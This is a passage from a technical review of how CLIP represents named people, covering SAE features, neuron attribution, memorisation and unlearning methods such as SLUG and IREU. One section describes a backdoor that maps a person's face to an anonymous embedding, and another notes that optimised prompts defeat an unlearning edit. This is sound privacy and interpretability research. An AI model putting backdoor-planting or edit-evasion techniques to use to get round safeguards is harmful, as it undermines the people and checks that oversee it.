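Here $\hat z$ is the image embedding, $t$ is the text vector, and $\hat v_j$ is the feature's direction after the same normalisation and projection. The bars stand for the average of a vector's entries. The formula ignores the constant that the normalisation adds, on the assumption that it is small.

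The factors in front of the large bracket measure how strong the feature is on this picture. Inside the bracket, the first term measures how closely the feature points towards the text, and the second is a correction. In an invented example, a photograph's embedding has a cosine of 0.28 with Merkel's name, and a feature for politicians has a cosine of 0.10 with her name and 0.50 with the photograph's embedding. The bracket is 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.28 = −0.04. The feature counts against her even though it points slightly towards her name, because it pulls the embedding towards politicians in general more than towards her. To explain why CLIP favours one name over another, a researcher can compute the score for each name and subtract one from the other.

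To test the scores, the researchers took 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet categories, set the ten highest-scoring features to zero one after another, and recorded how far the cosine with the category's name fell. They also started with every feature at zero and restored the highest-scoring ones first. Gradient-based scores did best overall. Integrated gradients did better when many features were removed, but took about ten times as much computation. Multiplying the activation by the first term alone worked about as well for removing features but often worse for restoring them, where the correction matters more. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the right answer or worked against it, so high activation is no better evidence of a feature's contribution than of a neuron's.

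Averaging scores over pictures of the category worked much better than averaging them over random pictures, so a search for Merkel's features should average over photographs of Merkel.

In ViT-L/14, the researchers gave each SAE feature the label that best matched its top pictures and found 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components. This comparison is biased towards the SAE, because the class token has only 1,024 dimensions and so has at most 1,024 principal components. Some features were close to named entities, including those for car logos and electronics brands. But the top pictures for most features did not look much alike.

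The researchers also used the scores to find features that influenced CLIP's matches when they shouldn't have. For each category, they computed each feature's average score and standard deviation on pictures of that category. They then looked at other pictures that CLIP matched strongly with the category's name, and flagged any feature that scored more than three standard deviations above its average. After checking the results by hand, they were left with more than 220 cases. Most came from ambiguous words, such as "crane", or compounds, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 involved printed text, and 57 involved misleading visual associations. Names can also be ambiguous ("Jordan" is a country and a basketball player), and this test could reveal a feature for flags that makes CLIP match photographs of other German politicians with Merkel's name.

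### Do features give better control than neurons?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how individual SAE features affect CLIP's output, using ViT-B/32 and SAEs with 49,152 features. They set each tested feature's activation to 150 on every patch, a value beyond which nothing further changed, and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted across 5,000 words. Their steerability score is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

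Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Another feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The score doesn't reflect whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promoted two words for the same thing.

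Features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and neurons only about 50. The researchers sampled a quarter of each, and their "neurons" seem to be the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, which would make 192 neurons and 12,288 features. That would be about one word for every four neurons and one for every 22 features, so the SAE's advantage comes from having more features, not from each feature being better than a neuron. An activation of 150 may also be far outside the normal range, which the researchers suggest as an explanation for features that had diffuse effects.

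Their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is closer to recognising people, although the task was to classify gender rather than name anyone. Blond hair is a misleading clue in this task, and CLIP's accuracy on the group it handled worst was 77.8%. The researchers looked for features that were more active on blond people and set them to zero. With strict limits on harm to the other groups, this raised the worst group's accuracy to 81.1% at best, compared with 78.9% for neurons chosen the same way. With looser limits, the best results were 86.7% for features and 80.6% for neurons. Removing random features changed almost nothing. Many people share a hair colour, so this is only indirect evidence about identity.

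*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons and features with the same method. It uses 100,000 ImageNet pictures to train a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's embedding space. Training pulls each mapped activation vector towards both the embedding of the picture that produced it and the text embedding of the label the model predicted. The same map can then be applied to a single neuron or feature, and its score for a word is the cosine similarity between the result and the word's embedding. Including the text embedding in training is meant to capture the unit's effect on the output as well as what it responds to.

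For each ImageNet category, the researchers chose the five highest-scoring units in layer 10 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, doubled them or set them to zero, and measured the change in accuracy. They ran the same test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the changes in percentage points. With no units altered, CLIP's accuracy was 61.1% and the ResNet's was 80.1%.

| Model | Units | How chosen | Doubled | Set to zero |
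|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Neurons | MICLIP | +1.10 | −1.50 |
| CLIP | SAE features | MICLIP | +5.88 | −17.70 |
| CLIP | Neurons | Highest activation | −8.05 | −23.30 |
| CLIP | SAE features | Highest activation | +0.43 | −15.94 |
| ResNet-50 | Neurons | MICLIP | +5.32 | −17.24 |
| ResNet-50 | SAE features | MICLIP | +3.89 | −10.99 |

For CLIP, features clearly beat the neurons that MICLIP picked. Setting the most active neurons to zero caused an even larger loss, but doubling them also did harm. This suggests that they matter to the model in general, because doubling them should have helped if they specifically supported the right category.

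The ResNet gave the opposite result, with neurons doing better than features. The definition of a neuron may explain the difference. In a ResNet, each channel passes through the ReLU separately, which favours individual channels that have a meaning of their own. In CLIP, Shi and colleagues took neurons to be dimensions of the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each dimension separately. A nonlinear function does act separately on each hidden unit of an MLP layer. The poor result for CLIP's "neurons" is therefore weak evidence about the MLP hidden units that Dai and colleagues scored in BERT. A fair test would compare a handful of SAE features with the same number of MLP hidden units, on the same people.

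The gains from doubling should also be treated with some caution. The researchers used each category's name to choose its units, so doubling those units pushes CLIP towards the answer they were chosen for. A test of specificity would also need results for other categories, which the figures don't show.

To test whether the learned map works for names that ImageNet lacks, the researchers tried it on a dataset of textures, where CLIP scored 44.8%. Doubling the chosen features raised the score by 2.0 points, and zeroing them lowered it by 5.0. A version trained only to match the pictures did better, with a rise of 2.8 and a drop of 6.9, while one trained only on predicted labels did worse. Training on ImageNet's predicted labels apparently makes the map specific to ImageNet's categories. For entities, the map would probably have to be trained on pictures and names of people.

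### What an SAE costs

An SAE doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, and feature scores can't account for what the SAE leaves out. Joseph and colleagues report that their SAEs limited to 64 active features captured between 68% and 83% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. The rest may include information that helps identify people. Telling Merkel from von der Leyen, for example, may depend on small differences that contribute little to the total variation, and training an SAE to minimise its average error does little to preserve them.

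Allowing more active features reduces the error but defeats the purpose of describing each token with only a few. For the MLP output in layer 5, one SAE captured 77% of the variation with an average of 368 active features per token. Another, with a weaker penalty on active features, captured 98% but used an average of 1,841, more than twice the 768 numbers in the output itself.

Before trusting a feature score, a researcher can replace CLIP's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check whether CLIP still recognises the person. If it doesn't, the information about that person was in the reconstruction error, and the researcher can't find it by scoring features.

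The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. The CelebA experiment with looser limits gave the following results in layer 9, for the group on which CLIP did worst:

| SAE used in layer 9 | Accuracy after removing blond features |
|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 77.8% |
| Trained on ImageNet, penalty on active features | 86.7% |
| Trained on ImageNet, 64 active features | 79.4% |
| Trained on ImageNet, 128 active features | 81.1% |
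| Trained on CelebA, 64 active features | 86.1% |

The same procedure in the same layer gained almost nine points with one SAE and less than two with another. With a limit of 64 active features, training on photographs of celebrities instead of ImageNet made a difference of nearly seven points. The published general-purpose SAEs were trained on ImageNet, whose categories include no named individuals, so they are poorly suited to finding features for particular people, such as politicians.

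Even a well-trained SAE may not learn one feature per entity. It could split Merkel across several features, say one for her at a podium and one for her in a crowd, each of which would look only moderately important. Or it could use one feature for her and other German politicians, with the differences between them lost in the reconstruction error. The outcome may depend on the number of features and on how often each person appears in the training images. A researcher therefore has to run the same checks on features as on neurons.

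### Recognising a person or remembering a photograph

A neuron or feature can also score well because CLIP memorised a training picture. A neuron that recognises Merkel must respond to photographs of her that CLIP has never seen. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 on a famous press photograph of her from the training data and almost none on 99 photographs that CLIP has never seen, while a second has an activation of about 4 on all 100. If the press photograph is in the test collection, both neurons may appear to help CLIP name her, but only the second recognises her.

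*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) introduced UnitMem, a measure that distinguishes these cases. It scores each unit by how sensitive it is to individual training pictures. A unit scores high if it responds mainly to one picture and low if it responds to a whole group. A unit can be a neuron in a transformer's fully connected layers or a channel in a convolutional network. Computing the score requires no labels or gradients.

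The study compared encoders that learn from pictures alone (self-supervised learning) with classifiers trained on labels. The self-supervised encoders had many units, spread across all layers, that memorised individual pictures. The classifiers' units were more sensitive to whole classes. In a small vision transformer, the fully connected (MLP) layers added more memorisation than the attention layers, 0.022 against 0.010 in the last block on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This fits the idea that MLP layers act as memories, although here they stored particular pictures.

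CLIP learns from captions, which work somewhat like labels, but it also learns to tell each picture apart from the others in its batch. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) asked whether its training is more like supervised or self-supervised learning. They trained CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, along with a supervised classifier and a self-supervised encoder, DINO, all using the same kind of vision transformer.

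| Part of the encoder | How CLIP's UnitMem compares |
|---|---|
| Early layers | Well below the self-supervised encoder, similar to the supervised one |
| Late layers | Above the self-supervised encoder, below the supervised one |

CLIP's early neurons therefore respond more to groups of pictures, and its late neurons more to individual ones. Gandelsman and colleagues also measured the largest second-order effects in the late layers, so a search for entity neurons will concentrate where memorised photographs are most likely to cause confusion. How much this matters for OpenAI's models is uncertain, because the COCO model went through a small dataset 100 times, whereas OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

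The same study found that CLIP memorises pictures with wrong captions most. The researchers shuffled the captions of 500 pictures and compared a model trained on these pairs with one that never saw them. Their memorisation score, based on how much better the first model matched each picture with its caption, averaged 0.586 for shuffled pairs and 0.440 for correctly captioned ones. A photograph of one of Merkel's aides with Merkel's name in the caption could be one of these wrongly captioned pictures. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder, so a score for the image encoder's neurons would capture only part of it.

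The simplest safeguard is to test on photographs taken after the model's release, which cannot have been in its training data. A low UnitMem value cannot replace this test, because a neuron that responds to every face would also have a low value.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Yona and colleagues sharply reduced the language model Qwen2.5-7B's recall about Barack Obama, but not about Trump, by changing a single neuron. This is the best evidence that one neuron can matter for one entity. Under superposition, a single neuron should rarely be that specific.

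The intervention is stronger than ablation, though, because multiplying an activation by a negative number reverses the neuron's contribution, which pushes the model away from what the neuron normally supports. The result shows that the neuron has a specific influence on recall about Obama, but not that silencing the neuron would remove that recall. For about a third of the entities tested, even this stronger intervention failed to produce a clean effect.

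Niu and colleagues at the University of Toronto dispute the "Knowledge Neuron Thesis", the idea that such neurons store facts. They found similar patterns for linguistic tasks, and argue that if a method finds equally neat sets of neurons for grammar and for capital cities, a neat set is not evidence of stored knowledge. They also found that editing the neurons didn't change the model's prediction.

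Dai and colleagues' results partly answer the second objection, since editing a few neurons changed BERT's answer in nearly half of cases. But BERT gave the intended new answer in only about a third of cases, a modest success rate if those neurons store the fact. The first objection is harder to answer, and Balogh's finding that general-purpose neurons dominate the top ranks in GPT-2 Small supports it. One can still defend the weaker claim that the neurons contribute to recall without storing anything. Attribution scores support that claim, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know which neurons CLIP uses to recognise Merkel.

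To test the first objection on an image encoder, a researcher could run the same procedure on control properties unrelated to identity, such as whether a photograph was taken at night or whether a person is wearing glasses. If the procedure finds equally small and consistent sets of neurons for these properties, the small size of the sets it finds for entities is not evidence that CLIP stores entities in neurons.

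The second objection also applies, but it is easier to deal with. Reporting both the margin and the chosen name, with the same close rivals throughout, shows whether an edit changed the answer or only shifted the score.

The evidence from Qwen applies least well to CLIP. An entity's name appears in a language model's prompt as the same few tokens every time, and the neurons for Trump and Obama were in very early layers. CLIP's image encoder has to identify a person from patches that differ in every photograph, and a patch in an early layer may contain only an ear or part of a collar. If CLIP has neurons as specific as Obama's in Qwen, they are more likely to be in its later layers.

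## Can CLIP be made to forget one entity by changing the part that was located?

CLIP can be made to forget a person, at least in the sense that it stops naming them. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025) did this in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* by changing a single weight matrix, and CLIP could still name most other celebrities. But this doesn't show that the matrix stored the person's identity, because changing a randomly chosen matrix also stopped CLIP from naming the person.

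Editing changes the weights themselves, unlike ablation, so it is a natural further test of whether certain weights store the link between Angela Merkel's face and her name.

A successful edit is still weak evidence that recognition was stored in the changed part, because CLIP uses many parts to get from a picture to a name. For example, if a neuron in an early block recognised Merkel and a later attention layer copied its signal into the class token, a researcher could stop CLIP from naming her by changing the neuron, the attention layer or even the final projection matrix. Each edit would show only that the changed part can control recognition.

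### Locating and editing in language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether facts are easiest to edit where they appear to be stored. They used the language model GPT-J and 652 facts it could state correctly, such as where Paris is. They located each fact with causal tracing, in which they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject ("Paris"), making the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how far the answer's probability recovered.

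Next, they used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into one MLP layer, and repeated this for nine different layers. Larger tracing effects did not generally predict more successful edits. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, which ROME uses by default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

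One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this makes a successful edit even weaker evidence of location, since the edit would have succeeded in almost any layer.

Comparing the located part with random parts can also mislead. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for attention heads that make the language model Alpaca-7B answer truthfully. They trained a classifier on each of its 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then shifted each of these heads' outputs by a vector based on the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers. This worked much better than making the same edit to 16 random heads.

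The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers trained the edits to be as effective as possible. Random heads then often worked as well as the selected ones. When the researchers edited a single random head at a time, five of the 24 they tried worked as well as fine-tuning the model without restricting the edit to particular heads. None of those five heads had an accurate classifier.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads did better at first because the selection and the edit relied on the same activations. A CLIP study could make the same mistake by using one set of Merkel photographs both to choose neurons and to calculate how to change them. However, truthfulness is a much broader target than one person's identity, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. CLIP chooses from a list of names, which is more like answering multiple-choice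 questions than writing free text, so location may matter somewhat more in CLIP.

### Removing a person by changing one matrix

Cai and colleagues call their method SLUG. By a "layer" they mean something smaller than a whole attention or MLP layer, such as one of the two weight matrices in an MLP. The method has six steps:

1. Collect 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of the person, and about 7,900 other captioned pictures.
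2. Define a forget loss $L_f$, which is one minus the average cosine between the person's pictures and their captions, and a retain loss $L_r$, which is CLIP's usual training loss on the other pictures.
3. Compute the gradients of both losses once, and use them to give each layer an importance score and an alignment score.
4. Discard any layer if another has both higher importance and lower alignment.
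5. Change each remaining layer separately, in one step along its forget gradient. Search for a step size that brings accuracy on the person to zero with as little damage as possible.
6. Keep the edit that leaves the lowest accuracy on the person. If several are equal, choose the one with the highest general accuracy.

For a layer with weights $\theta_l$, the two scores and the update are

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \cos(\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f,\ \nabla_{\theta_l} L_r), \qquad \theta_l^{*} = \theta_l + \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f$$

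where $\lambda$ is the step size. Importance measures how strongly the layer's weights affect the match between the person's pictures and captions, relative to the size of the weights. Low alignment means that a small step which weakens this match should do little harm to other matches. (The paper prints a minus sign in the update, but with this loss, subtracting the gradient would strengthen the match.)

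The researchers targeted five people, apparently in ViT-B/32, and compared SLUG with other ways of choosing what to change. The table shows how often CLIP's first choice was right on images of the target person, on a set of 100 celebrities and on ImageNet.

| What they changed | Target person | Celebrities | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.1% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Layer chosen by SLUG | 0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
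| One random layer | 0% | 52.9% | 33.4% |
| One layer, chosen by importance alone | 0% | 42.0% | 21.0% |
| One layer, chosen by alignment alone | 0% | 54.2% | 31.1% |
| All layers left after step 4 | 0% | 51.6% | 59.9% |
| All layers | 0% | 53.7% | 59.7% |

Every edit reduced accuracy on the target to zero, so the only possible evidence about location is how little else changed. SLUG's edit lowered accuracy by three percentage points on celebrities and hardly at all on ImageNet, while editing a random layer lowered it by 8.5 and 27 points. However, the comparison favoured SLUG because its layer was the best of several tried. A fairer control would use the best of the same number of random layers.

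Choosing a layer by importance alone did more damage than choosing one at random. A layer can strongly affect one person's score because it affects everything CLIP does. The same could be true of a neuron with a high attribution score for Merkel.

SLUG also works on the image encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. When the model was edited to forget each of ten people separately, the share of photographs in which it named the person correctly fell from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. In the examples shown, the model edited to forget Taylor Swift called her a "woman" but still named other female celebrities. The edit seems to have removed her identity but kept the general category. The edits also impaired the model's visual perception somewhat, lowering its average score on a test of this ability from 1,481 to 1,296.

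Cai and colleagues don't claim that SLUG completely erases anything. They also used SLUG on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to stop it from producing images of churches. Ordinary prompts then produced a church 4% of the time, but prompts optimised to defeat the edit did so 80% of the time.

### Does this rule out MLP neurons?

To remove Elon Musk from ViT-B/16, SLUG selected the attention output projection in block 9, which is the tenth of 12 because the code counts from zero. This matrix combines the results of the block's attention heads before adding them to the residual stream, so a search limited to MLP neurons could not have selected it.

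MLP neurons may still be the part of CLIP that recognises Musk. Blocks 0 to 8 run before this matrix, so the edit doesn't change their activations on a photograph of him. If neurons there identified him before the edit, they still do. A classifier trained on those activations would recognise him equally well before and after the edit, even though CLIP no longer gives his name.

This would fit Gandelsman and colleagues' findings on how neurons affect the image embedding through later attention heads. The edited matrix may simply have been part of the route from Musk's neurons to the class token. Or the attention layer may help recognise him, for example by combining information from different parts of his face. A researcher could investigate by measuring the neurons' second-order effects before and after the edit. If their contribution to Musk's margin disappears while their activations stay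 the same, the edit has cut their route to the embedding.

The chosen layer also varies between models. For Musk in ViT-L/14, SLUG chose the first matrix of the last MLP layer, which contains the keys of all 4,096 neurons in that layer. In the larger EVA01-g-14, it chose an attention matrix in the text encoder. A study that scores only the image encoder's neurons would miss that matrix too.

SLUG selects a whole weight matrix, so even when it chooses one in an MLP, it doesn't show which neurons matter. The attention matrix in ViT-B/16 has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, as many as the keys and values of 384 MLP neurons combined.

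### Locating identity with swapped faces

In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tried to stop portrait generators from producing new pictures of a particular person. These programs take a photograph and a written instruction, and use CLIP's image encoder (here ViT-L/14) to represent the face. *IREU* uses pairs of pictures to select which part of the encoder's output to change.

The researchers took one photograph of the target and used face-swapping software to make a copy with somebody else's face but the same clothes, pose and background. They ran both pictures through the encoder and subtracted the copy's vector from the original's, $\Delta z = z - z_{\text{swap}}$. They then selected the 40% of dimensions with the largest differences, whether positive or negative.

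These are dimensions of the encoder's output, not MLP neurons. Many neurons throughout the encoder can affect each dimension, so a large difference in one dimension doesn't show which neurons caused it.

To remove the person, the researchers defined a new output for the photograph:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(M \odot \Delta z)$$

$M$ is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is 100. They then trained the whole image encoder to produce $\tilde z$ for the target's photograph while keeping its output for other people unchanged. The face swap determined which outputs should change but did not limit which weights were trained.

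The shift is extreme. For example, if a selected dimension were 0.5 for the original photograph and 0.3 for the swapped one, its new value would be 0.5 + 100 × 0.2 = 20.5, probably far outside its normal range. Such a change destroys a person's likeness, but this is weak evidence of what the dimension normally does.

The table compares IREU with two alternatives. The baseline pushes the whole output away from its original value, and BIA, an earlier method, changes the image generator instead of the encoder. A face-recognition network scored how closely the target's generated portraits matched the original photograph, and how closely other people's portraits from after the edit matched those from before it. A good method has a low score for the target and a high score for other people.

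| People removed | Method | Target | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | BIA | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| One | Baseline | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| One | IREU | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Five | BIA | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Five | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Five | IREU | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Restricting the change to selected dimensions probably helped to protect other people. But the baseline also lacks IREU's fixed target output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection. In a separate test, other people's portraits got worse as the researchers selected more dimensions, especially above 40%. This could simply mean that changing fewer dimensions does less harm, whichever ones they are, so the right control would be to change a random 40%.

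The selection was fairly stable. When the researchers swapped ten different faces into one target's photograph, two selections shared about 70% of their dimensions on average, compared with 40% by chance. However, certain dimensions changed most often across 1,000 pairs of pictures. These may respond to facial identity in general, or they may vary more regardless of what changes in the picture. Changing the background instead of the face would help to tell these explanations apart.

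None of these results measure whether CLIP can still choose the person's name from a list.

### Forgetting a face without locating it

*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) removed faces from CLIP without trying to locate where they were represented. It used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a set way to a particular trigger. The trigger was a person's face, and the response was an anonymous embedding averaged over photographs of many celebrities.

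The researchers taught the image encoder this rule by pasting the person's face into everyday photographs and training the encoder to give all of them the anonymous embedding. They also trained it to treat ordinary pictures as before, and penalised large changes to the weights. About 30 photographs of a person were enough.

The researchers checked the result with the test from *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, which a person passes if CLIP finds the right name with at least one of several prompts. Everyone they removed had passed beforehand. In ViT-B/32, none of the removed people passed when they removed one or two at once, but 11.6% still passed when they removed 64 together. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test pictures, fell by about four percentage points after one removal and 4.7 after 64.

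After 64 removals, CLIP's accuracy at naming people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, fell from 54.0% to 0.24%. The researchers suspect that the encoder had forgotten faces in general, though the removals would seem successful if judged only on the removed people. The embeddings of different faces are close together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.30 for captions containing different names. This may be why it is hard to move one face without moving others.

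### Comparing scores with edits in CLIP

SLUG's comparison of layers partly repeats for CLIP what Hase and colleagues did for language models. It shows that the choice of layer affects how much an edit damages CLIP's recognition of other people. But it doesn't show whether layers with better scores are better places to edit for each person, and it doesn't score single neurons.

To make the comparison for neurons, a researcher could rank the neurons for each of 50 people CLIP can name. For each person, the researcher would train an edit that changes only the value vectors of the top 20 neurons, then train the same kind of edit on many random sets of 20 neurons from the same layers. Training edits on sets from the middle of the ranking as well would test whether higher scores predict better edits.

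The researcher should stop each edit at the same accuracy on new photographs of the target, say 10%, because a stronger edit will usually do more damage elsewhere. The researcher could then compare how much accuracy falls for similar people. If editing Merkel's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy on other politicians by two points on average, and editing random sets reduced it by 15, the top 20 would be an unusually precise place to edit. If accuracy fell by two points in both cases, the success of the edit would be no evidence that the ranking had located anything.
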